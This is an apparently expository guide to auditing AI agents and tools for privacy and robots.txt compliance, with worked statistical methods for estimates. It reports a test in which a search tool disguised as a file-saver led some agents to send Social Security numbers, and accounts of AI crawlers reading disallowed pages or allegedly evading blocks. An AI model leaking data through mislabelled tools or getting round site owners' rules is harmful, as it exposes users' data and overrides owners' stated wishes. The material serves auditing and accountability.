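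A parameter shows only that a GPT could send a kind of data. To see what GPTs actually sent, Carrillo and colleagues set up three small services and connected GPTs to them. A weather service received the location exactly as the user had typed it, and nothing when the user gave none. A service with a field for the original text received the full prompt, including personal details, although the field's description included an instruction to mask names. A service for writing CVs received every detail in the prompt that matched one of its many fields. These tests show that the fields can carry personal data, but not how often they do in ordinary use. The GPTs also date from 2024, before OpenAI opened its reviewed directory of apps.

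### Checking a policy while the agent runs

Zheng, Chen and Hu, in *AudAgent*, built a tool that compares an agent's behaviour with a policy as the agent works. It has four steps:

1. Several language models read the policy separately. Each extracts entries that list a type of data, how the provider collects it, the purpose, who receives it and how long the provider keeps it. AudAgent keeps the entries on which enough models agree.
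2. While the agent runs, Presidio, an open-source program from Microsoft, finds personal data in the text that the agent sends and receives. AudAgent notes whether the user supplied each item directly, whether the task used it, which tool received it, and how much time has passed since collection.
3. A graph of terms connects specific data to broader wording in the policy, so that an email address counts as "contact information".
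4. An automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, tracks each type of data.

Suppose a policy allows an agent to collect the user's email address, use it for the task, send it to Google Workspace and keep it for 30 days. When the user types the address, the automaton moves to "collected". It moves to "processed" when the agent uses the address and to "disclosed" when Google Workspace receives it. If the agent sends the address to a search engine instead, no rule allows the move, so AudAgent reports a violation and can block the request.

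The researchers also tested how four agents, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, handled US Social Security numbers. The user asked each agent to search the web for the number, check whether it had leaked, and save it to a file. All four agents refused to use a web search tool that was openly labelled. When the researchers disguised a search tool as a tool for saving files, GPT-4o still refused, DeepSeek's model warned the user and asked for confirmation, and Claude and Gemini went ahead.

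This is good evidence that an agent can send sensitive data to the wrong place when a tool's description is false. But it doesn't show that the agents broke their providers' policies, because none of the four policies had an explicit rule about Social Security numbers. AudAgent stopped the transfers with a rule the researchers had added. Zheng and colleagues also say the behaviour violates US law, citing the Privacy Act of 1974, but that Act mainly binds government agencies, and the users had asked the agents to handle their own numbers.

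AudAgent needs access to the running agent because it reads the traffic between the agent's control software, its model and its tools. The researchers assume that the control software runs on the user's device, so an outsider could not use AudAgent on a cloud agent. Even on the user's device, the tool measures retention by how long an item keeps reappearing in the agent's activity, not by when the provider deletes its copy.

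### When a model misreads the policy

Language models often differ in what they extract from the same policy. When Zheng and colleagues gave four models Google's policy for Gemini, Claude extracted 20 categories of data and DeepSeek's model extracted only 12. Gemini missed three categories in Anthropic's policy, including log information.

Voting removes some of these errors. If each of four models is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, an entry with three votes out of four has a 94% chance of being correct. The real figure is probably lower, because models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. Even at 94%, an auditor relying on 200 such entries should expect about 12 to be wrong.

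Voting can also throw out a correct entry. Only DeepSeek's model identified a passage on temporary chats in the retention section of OpenAI's policy. A rule that requires three votes would drop that passage, and an auditor could then accuse OpenAI of leaving out something it had disclosed.

A company can lose customers over a false accusation, and the auditor can face a defamation claim. The auditor should therefore treat the models' results as a list of cases to check. Before the auditor names a company, a person should read all of its policy documents for the relevant date and look for a passage that permits the flow.

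### What robots.txt covers

Site owners have used robots.txt since 1994 to set access rules for automated visitors, which comply voluntarily. Owners name a visitor in the file, or use an asterisk for all visitors, and list the paths that visitor may or may not read. Many also request a minimum delay between page requests, although this is not part of the official standard.

Many news publishers now use robots.txt to disallow AI companies' bots. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) found that the share of reputable news sites disallowing at least one AI bot rose from 23% in September 2023 to about 60% in May 2025. Between 40% and 50% disallowed ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for users.

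Companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to visits started by a user. OpenAI's documentation states that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a user starts each visit. Google takes a similar position on its user-triggered fetchers. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent*, Google added Google-Agent, which browses for AI products such as Project Mariner, to this group in March 2026. Search Engine Journal also reports that Perplexity's fetcher for user requests generally ignores robots.txt, while Anthropic states that all three of its bots respect it.

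The robots.txt standard adopted in 2022 sets out rules for "automatic clients known as crawlers", so the dispute is over whether an agent working for one person is a crawler. Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) compares the company's assistant to a human one who looks something up on request, and argues that it does not build a database from what it reads. A site owner can reply that the agent's visits load the server no matter who asked the question, and that an agent may open dozens of pages without seeing an advertisement. An owner who disallows ChatGPT-User by name also clearly intends the rule to cover visits on behalf of users.

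Without settling this argument, an auditor can report separately whether the agent followed robots.txt and whether its provider had promised that it would. If ChatGPT-User and Claude-User both read a disallowed page, only Anthropic has broken a promise. Whether a provider has broken a promise also depends on the date. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*, OpenAI's earlier documentation included ChatGPT-User among the bots that followed robots.txt.

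### Testing whether bots comply

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested how bots responded to four versions of the robots.txt file on one busy university website. The first, the site's original file, allowed almost everything. The second specified a 30-second delay between requests, the third allowed only one section of the site, and the fourth disallowed every page. Each version ran for two weeks, and eight bots, mostly from search engines, were exempt from the last two versions.

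| Bot | Kept the 30-second delay | Stayed in the allowed section | Read no pages except robots.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |

The percentages are shares of requests, except for the delay, where they are shares of the gaps between requests. They can mislead on their own. ChatGPT-User kept the delay 91% of the time, but it had done so even more often before the file specified one, so its high score doesn't show that it was obeying the file. A bot that made only one request also counted as keeping the delay. The change from the original file is better evidence. By that measure, ClaudeBot and GPTBot clearly responded to the last two files, and PerplexityBot showed no detectable response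 to the last one.

Average compliance across bot types fell from 62% for the delay to 31% and then 26% for the stricter files. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. They may be right, but the test is weak evidence because they measured compliance differently for each file and tried each file only once, on one site.

Some bots may have broken a rule because they had not yet fetched the robots.txt file that contained it. Fifteen of the 47 bots in each of the last two tests never requested the file. On other sites in the study, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently checked it at least once a week. An outdated copy could explain why ChatGPT-User ignored the third file and obeyed the fourth, though the logs are not enough to confirm this.

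Impostors explain little of the non-compliance. For bots with over 90% of their traffic from one network, the researchers treated visits from other networks as possible forgeries. Only 33 of Googlebot's 9,103 visits fell into this group. The university had already filtered out some impostors, so a less protected site might see more.

More recent figures from Search Engine Journal suggest that ChatGPT-User now often reads disallowed pages, as it did on nearly half of the European sites that had disallowed it by name. This fits OpenAI's revised documentation and shows how quickly a compliance result can go out of date.

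To test one agent, the auditor can publish a page containing a canary value at a unique address and ask the agent a question that only this page answers. If the agent answers correctly, the auditor disallows it by name in robots.txt, waits, and repeats the test with a new page and value. Google's crawlers recheck the file about once a day, but other bots can take more than a week, so the auditor should test again after two weeks.

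| Requested robots.txt | Fetched the page | What the auditor can report |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The agent complied in this run |
| Yes | Yes | The agent fetched the page despite the rule |
| No | Yes | The agent did not check, or relied on an old copy |
| No | No | No evidence either way |

The auditor should also make sure that bot detection does not block the request for robots.txt itself. As Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues explain, the standard allows a crawler to assume no restrictions if the server answers with an error in the 400 range, such as "forbidden". A site with strict bot detection can therefore permit crawling by accident.

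### Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around site owners' rules. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they disallowed its two declared bots in robots.txt and blocked them. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes how Cloudflare tested this. The company bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots, blocked Perplexity's declared ones, and asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity's answers contained details of the sites' content.

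Cloudflare reports that when it blocked Perplexity's declared bot, requests arrived from a visitor that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. They came from addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges and moved between networks. In the same test of ChatGPT, the ChatGPT-User bot read robots.txt and stopped, and no other visitor followed. Using a fingerprint based on machine learning and network signals, Cloudflare estimated that Perplexity's disguised crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains.

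Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused it with other customers of BrowserBase, a company that rents out browsers in the cloud, and said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. It also complained that Cloudflare had not explained its method or answered questions. Fast Company Middle East noted that Perplexity did not deny bypassing robots.txt, but defended doing so on behalf of users.

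The better supported of the accusation's two claims is that Perplexity obtained pages whose owner had disallowed and blocked it. The test domains are strong evidence for this, because nobody else had an obvious reason to visit them just after Cloudflare asked Perplexity about them, and Perplexity did not explain in its reply how it got their content. Blaming BrowserBase would be a weak defence, since Perplexity admits using it and could have fetched the pages that way.

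The estimate of 3 to 6 million requests is much weaker, because it depends on a fingerprint that outsiders cannot check. If the fingerprint recognised BrowserBase's browsers in general, it would have counted the traffic of every BrowserBase customer. By Perplexity's figures, at most 1.5% of the requests would then have been Perplexity's. Neither Perplexity nor Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots, published records that would settle the matter, and both had a commercial interest in the outcome.

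Before the dispute was resolved, Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the fingerprint to a blocking rule available to all its customers. If the fingerprint was too broad, the rule also blocked unrelated companies. An auditor in Cloudflare's position could have identified the exact request behind Perplexity's answer by giving each visitor a different canary value, as Seiden and colleagues did. The auditor could have published that result immediately and withheld the estimate of total traffic until BrowserBase had checked it against its own records.

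### Breaches of policy, platform rules and law

A single flow can break a provider's own policy, a platform's rules, the law, or any combination of them. Each accusation needs different evidence.

| Accusation | What the auditor must show |
|---|---|
| The provider broke its stated policy | The text in force on that date, a recorded flow that contradicts it, the recipient's identity, and no exception in the provider's other documents |
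| The provider or developer broke a platform's rule | The rule's text and date, evidence that it applied to this company or agent, and a record of the conduct |
| The provider broke the law | The facts above, plus which country's law applies, whether the user consented, whether an exception applies, and sometimes intent or harm |

The developers of GPTs without a usable privacy policy had made no promise to break, but they probably broke a platform rule, because OpenAI required a valid policy from anyone who connected a GPT to an outside service. Whether they also broke the law would depend on where their users lived, what data the GPTs actually sent, and whether the developers were large enough for the law to apply.

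A company that violates its own privacy policy may be breaking the law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can hold companies to their published privacy notices under Section 5 of the FTC Act, according to King and colleagues. In Europe, omitting a practice from the policy may also be unlawful, because data-protection law requires companies to tell people how they use personal data. Italy's regulator found that OpenAI's policy did not meet this requirement, though OpenAI contested the case.

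The legal status of robots.txt is less settled, though some legal scholars argue that ignoring the file can have legal consequences. An auditor whose log shows an agent reading a disallowed page can report that the agent did not follow the site's stated rule. To call the visit illegal, the auditor would need a lawyer's analysis of the site's terms, any technical block the agent got around, and the law where the site operates.

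## Turning the records into an estimate

After comparing the recordings with the policies, the auditor gives each sampled tool one of three labels: flagged for undisclosed sharing, not flagged, or not reached. A hypothetical audit can show how to turn these labels into a percentage that others can rely on.

A registry lists 10,000 tools that run on the user's computer. The 1,000 most popular receive 80% of all calls. The auditor draws 200 tools at random from the popular group and 200 from the rest, then tries to run each one and record its traffic. A program called the detector flags any tool that sends data to a third party not covered by the tool's privacy policy. The auditor cannot test some tools because they demand a paid account or fail to start.

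| Group | Listed | Share of calls | Sampled | Reached | Flagged | Flagged, as a share of reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1,000 | 80% | 200 | 160 | 48 | 30% |
| Other | 9,000 | 20% | 200 | 180 | 18 | 10% |

### Weighting by listing and by use

Adding the two groups together gives 66 flagged tools out of 340, or 19.4%. This figure describes neither the registry nor its use, because the auditor sampled one in five popular tools but only one in 45 of the others. The auditor has to weight each group by its real size:

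share of listed tools = (0.1 × 30%) + (0.9 × 10%) = 12%

share of calls = (0.8 × 30%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 26%

Survey statisticians often do the same calculation by giving each unit a weight. Each popular tool that the auditor reached represents 6.25 listed tools (1,000 ÷ 160), and each of the others represents 50 (9,000 ÷ 180). The flagged tools therefore represent 300 + 900 = 1,200 of the 10,000.

Flagged tools make up 12% of the tools on offer and receive an estimated 26% of calls. The share of calls that leak data may be lower, because a tool may share data in only some of its calls. The 26% estimate also holds only if flagged tools receive as many calls as the others in their group. An auditor who has call counts for individual tools can weight by those instead.

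### Correcting for the detector's errors

Both percentages count flags, and some flags are wrong. To measure how often, the auditor builds 100 test tools with planted undisclosed sharing, and the detector finds 80 of them, a recall of 80%. It also flags 10 of 200 tools that reviewers have confirmed as harmless, a false-alarm rate of 5%. The share of tools it flags is then:

observed rate = (recall × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

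Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen (1978) published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, a paper on medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

This is (30 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5) = 33.3% for the popular tools and (10 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5) = 6.7% for the others. The average is 9.3% when weighted by listing and 28.0% when weighted by use.

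The correction lowers one result and raises the other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to language models that grade answers and shows where the correction changes direction. With this detector, missed cases and false alarms cancel out at a true rate of 20%. The raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above. Among the 180 less popular tools, the corrected rate implies 12 real cases. The detector would find about 9.6 of them and add 8.4 false alarms, so nearly half of its 18 flags are probably wrong.

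A single accuracy figure, such as the 93.5% that Guo and colleagues reported for their filter of MCP projects, is not enough for this correction because, as with encrypted traffic, a detector can score well without finding anything. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) tested a detector for agents double-checking a tool's result. It matched a human reviewer's judgment in 83% of cases, but answering "no" every time would have matched in 93%.

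### When the error rates are themselves uncertain

The auditor measured recall on 100 tools and the false-alarm rate on 200, so both are estimates. Rogan and Gladen's formula for the standard error includes this uncertainty:

standard error = √(A + B + C) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

| Term | Source of uncertainty | Formula | Value by listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The sample of tools | Variance of the weighted observed rate | 0.000418 |
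| B | The test of recall | True rate² × recall × (1 − recall) ÷ 100 | 0.000014 |
| C | The test of false alarms | (1 − true rate)² × false-alarm rate × (1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ 200 | 0.000195 |

The standard error by listing is 3.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 9.3% ± 6.5 points. By use, the interval is 28.0% ± 8.7 points. Leaving out B and C would wrongly narrow these intervals to ± 5.3 and ± 7.7 points.

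In the estimate by listing, the test of false alarms adds far more uncertainty than the test of recall, because most listed tools are harmless. The auditor should therefore test more harmless tools than planted cases. Lee and colleagues suggest finding the best split with a pilot of about ten cases of each kind. For this estimate, the best split would be about 250 harmless tools and 50 planted cases.

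Lower recall also widens the interval. If recall were 35% instead of 80%, the formula would divide by 0.30 instead of 0.75, and the same sampling error would produce an interval two and a half times as wide.

When a practice is rare, false alarms can account for every apparent case, as a study of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, shows. In April 2020, 50 of 3,330 people (1.5%) tested positive, and the researchers estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county had been infected. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the data in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. The test had given 2 false alarms among 401 samples known to be negative, so its false-alarm rate was probably about 0.5% but could have been 1.5%, enough to explain every positive result. Their 95% interval for the infection rate ran from 0 to 1.8%.

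If the observed rate is below the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative estimate. The auditor can then report zero with an upper limit, but should also check whether the false-alarm rate applies to these tools. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) stresses that error rates measured on one set of cases must also hold for the set being corrected. Error rates measured on planted cases may not hold for real ones if the planted cases are easier to find.

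The same problem can arise between groups. Suppose the less popular tools have vaguer privacy policies and the detector's false-alarm rate for them is really 10%. All 18 flags in that group could then be false, and the estimate by listing would fall from 9.3% to 3.3%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a language model graded two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The shared correction increased the error because the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. An auditor comparing popular tools with the others should therefore measure the detector's error rates separately in each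 group.

### Tools the auditor could not reach

So far, the estimates assume that the unreached tools share data as often as the reached ones in the same group. Without this assumption, the auditor can calculate the two extremes, as for the skills that failed to download:

lowest rate = share reached × corrected rate

highest rate = lowest rate + share not reached

| | Popular | Other | By listing | By use |
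|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reached | 20% | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| None of them share data | 26.7% | 6.0% | 8.1% | 22.5% |
| All of them share data | 46.7% | 16.0% | 19.1% | 40.5% |

The width of each range equals the weighted share of tools the auditor did not reach. The range weighted by use is wider because popular tools more often required an account.

At this sample size, sampling error alone would give intervals about 11 points wide by listing and 15 points wide by use, compared with 11 and 18 points for the unreached tools. Sampling four times as many tools would halve the width due to sampling error but leave the width due to unreached tools unchanged. In a larger audit, unreached tools would account for most of the width, so getting accounts and retrying failures would do more good than sampling more tools.

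According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran considered worst-case ranges of this kind for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often too wide to be useful. The economist Charles Manski revived the idea decades later. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies it to a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. Among respondents who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a margin of sampling error of 2.5 points. But only about 1.4% of the voters the pollsters tried to reach responded. Without any assumption about the preferences of the rest, the estimate becomes 50.1% ± 49.3 points.

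That range overstates the uncertainty about the election, since pollsters know something about the people who do not answer and can compare past polls with past results. Auditors of AI tools have no true figure to compare their estimates with later, so the case for showing the full range is stronger.

When many servers have no result, the possible values for the whole population can span a wide range. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) started from 21,097 catalogued MCP servers, obtained code-analysis results for 4,292 of them, and flagged 2,818 for possible vulnerabilities. That is 66% of the analysed servers. The share of the whole catalogue could be anywhere from 13%, if no other server would be flagged, to 93%, if all of them would be. Much of this range comes from the study's deliberate exclusion of remote services, copies and archived projects. Defining the population as local open-source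 servers from the start would narrow the range without any assumption about the excluded ones.

*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* reports scan results for only 7 of 179 remote endpoints. Of the 76 that responded, 63 required a login and 6 failed during the connection. The scanner found no problem in the remaining 7. Because the other 172 went unchecked, the share of all 179 endpoints with a problem could be anywhere from 0 to 96%, even if the scanner never makes a mistake.

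Knowing why tools are missing can narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), a study of HIV in Malawi, assumes that test results lost through careless record-keeping are missing at random and applies worst-case limits only to the other missing results. Suppose 25 of the 40 unreached popular tools and 14 of the 20 others failed because the auditor's own software crashed. If the crashes had nothing to do with the tools, the auditor can leave those 39 tools out of the sample, which narrows the range to 8.9–12.6% by listing and 25.7–33.2% by use.

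The auditor needs evidence that such failures are random. Adeniji and colleagues lost 34% of one model's runs to server errors, and 94% of those errors happened before any tool had returned a result. Those early errors could not have depended on whether the tool's result was faulty, which was what the study varied. But a crash that happens while a tool is sending data to a tracker could depend on the behavior the auditor is measuring.

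A weaker assumption can also lower the upper limit. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, had test results for only about 0.5% of people in Illinois. They assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, since testing went mainly to those with symptoms. This reduced the upper limit on the infection rate from nearly 100% to 51.7%. If the audit similarly assumed that unreached tools share data no more often than reached ones, the upper limits would fall to 9.3% by listing and 28.0% by use. This assumption is hard to defend for the audit because, although a tool that charges for access may have less reason to sell data, a tool that blocks testing may be hiding data sharing.

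### Resampling whole publishers

The intervals above still treat every tool as independent. Resampling whole domains made the interval about three times as wide for the remote endpoints that Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found an effect of the same size on DROP, a language-model test with several questions about each passage.

The auditor can allow for shared publishers with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random redraws of the data:

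1. Draw publishers at random from the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until there are as many as before. Include all of a publisher's sampled tools, whether or not the auditor reached them.
2. Redraw the 100 planted and 200 harmless test tools in the same way, and recalculate the detector's recall and false-alarm rate.
3. Correct the rates, weight them, and calculate the lowest and highest results for the unreached tools.
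4. Repeat this 10,000 times. Report the value that 2.5% of the lowest results fall below and the value that 2.5% of the highest results exceed.

The second step follows Edwards and colleagues, who recommend redrawing the validation data along with the main sample. Redrawing both also avoids a weakness of simpler methods. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* covers four ways to calculate an interval for the corrected rate. Three treat the detector's error rates as known exactly, and the fourth, Rogan and Gladen's own, performs poorly because it relies on a rough approximation. The hand-calculated intervals above share this weakness.

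If shared publishers increase the sampling error by a fifth, the final ranges are roughly 1–27% by listing and 14–49% by use. These ranges cover sampling error, uncertainty about the detector, and every possible result for the unreached tools.

One large publisher can dominate these results. Suppose 10 of the 18 flagged tools in the less popular group come from the same company. About 37% of the redraws will leave that company out, giving the group a corrected rate of around zero. Redraws that include the company twice will give a rate of around 13%. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that the bootstrap can become unreliable when one or two clusters (here, publishers) differ greatly from the rest. In that case, the auditor should publish the result with and without the company. A sample with few publishers is also a problem. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) cites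 a common rule of thumb that requires 30 to 50 clusters.

### Many comparisons

An auditor will often want to know which kinds of tool share the most data. Suppose the auditor compares each of 20 categories with the rest and calls a difference significant if one at least that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even when the categories do not differ.

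The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.25%. Adeniji and colleagues used it when they tested whether limits on an agent's steps and text length affected its score. One of five comparisons for one model had a p-value of 0.039, below the usual 5% threshold but above the corrected threshold of 1%. Further runs suggested that most of the apparent effect was ordinary variation.

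Bonferroni is strict and will miss some real differences. That is acceptable when the auditor plans to publish a claim about a category, but not when the aim is only to choose tools for a closer look. In that case, the auditor can limit the expected share of false leads instead, for example to 10%.

The correction works only if the auditor counts every comparison, including those that found nothing. The auditor should also choose the detector and its settings in advance. The three ClawHub scanners disagreed on 38% of skills, so an auditor who chose among them after seeing the results could have reported very different estimates.

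### The results statement

The published result should fit on one page, with an appendix for the code, data and crawl details listed in Gundelach and colleagues' reporting checklist. Fiedler recommends stating whether the figures are corrected, which sources of uncertainty the interval covers, and how accurate the detector is. For the invented audit, the statement could read as follows.

**Undisclosed data sharing by tools in the registry, November 2026**

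We estimate that 9% of listed tools send data to third parties that their privacy policies do not cover, and that these tools receive 28% of calls. For both figures, we assume that the tools we could not reach resemble those we could. If we drop that assumption and allow for sampling and detector error, the ranges are 1–27% of tools and 14–49% of calls.

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Population | 10,000 tools in the public registry that run on the user's computer |
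| Date | List saved on 2 November 2026; tests from 3 to 20 November |
| Versions | The tool versions and privacy policies available on 2 November; one version of the agent and the detector throughout |
| Sample | 200 of the 1,000 most popular tools and 200 of the other 9,000, drawn at random |
| Observation point | Network traffic on our own computer, using invented personal data |
| Not reached | 40 popular tools (20%) and 20 others (10%), mostly because they required a paid account |
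| Flagged | 48 of 160 popular tools and 18 of 180 others |
| Detector | Found 80 of 100 planted cases; wrongly flagged 10 of 200 harmless tools; we assumed the same error rates for both groups |
| Range from unreached tools alone | 8.1–19.1% of tools; 22.5–40.5% of calls |
| Interval | 95%, from redrawing whole publishers and the detector's test cases |

The data do not support these claims:

- **"All 66 flagged tools share data."** About 14 of the flags are probably false, and we have not checked them individually.
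- **"The other tools are safe."** The detector misses about one case in five, and we could not see what a company's server passes on.
- **"28% of calls leak data."** We measured which tools share data, not how often they do it.
- **"These companies broke the law."** We compared traffic with privacy policies and did not assess legal duties.
- **"Undisclosed sharing is increasing."** We measured it once.
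- **"Company-internal or remote tools behave the same way."** Our sample contained neither.
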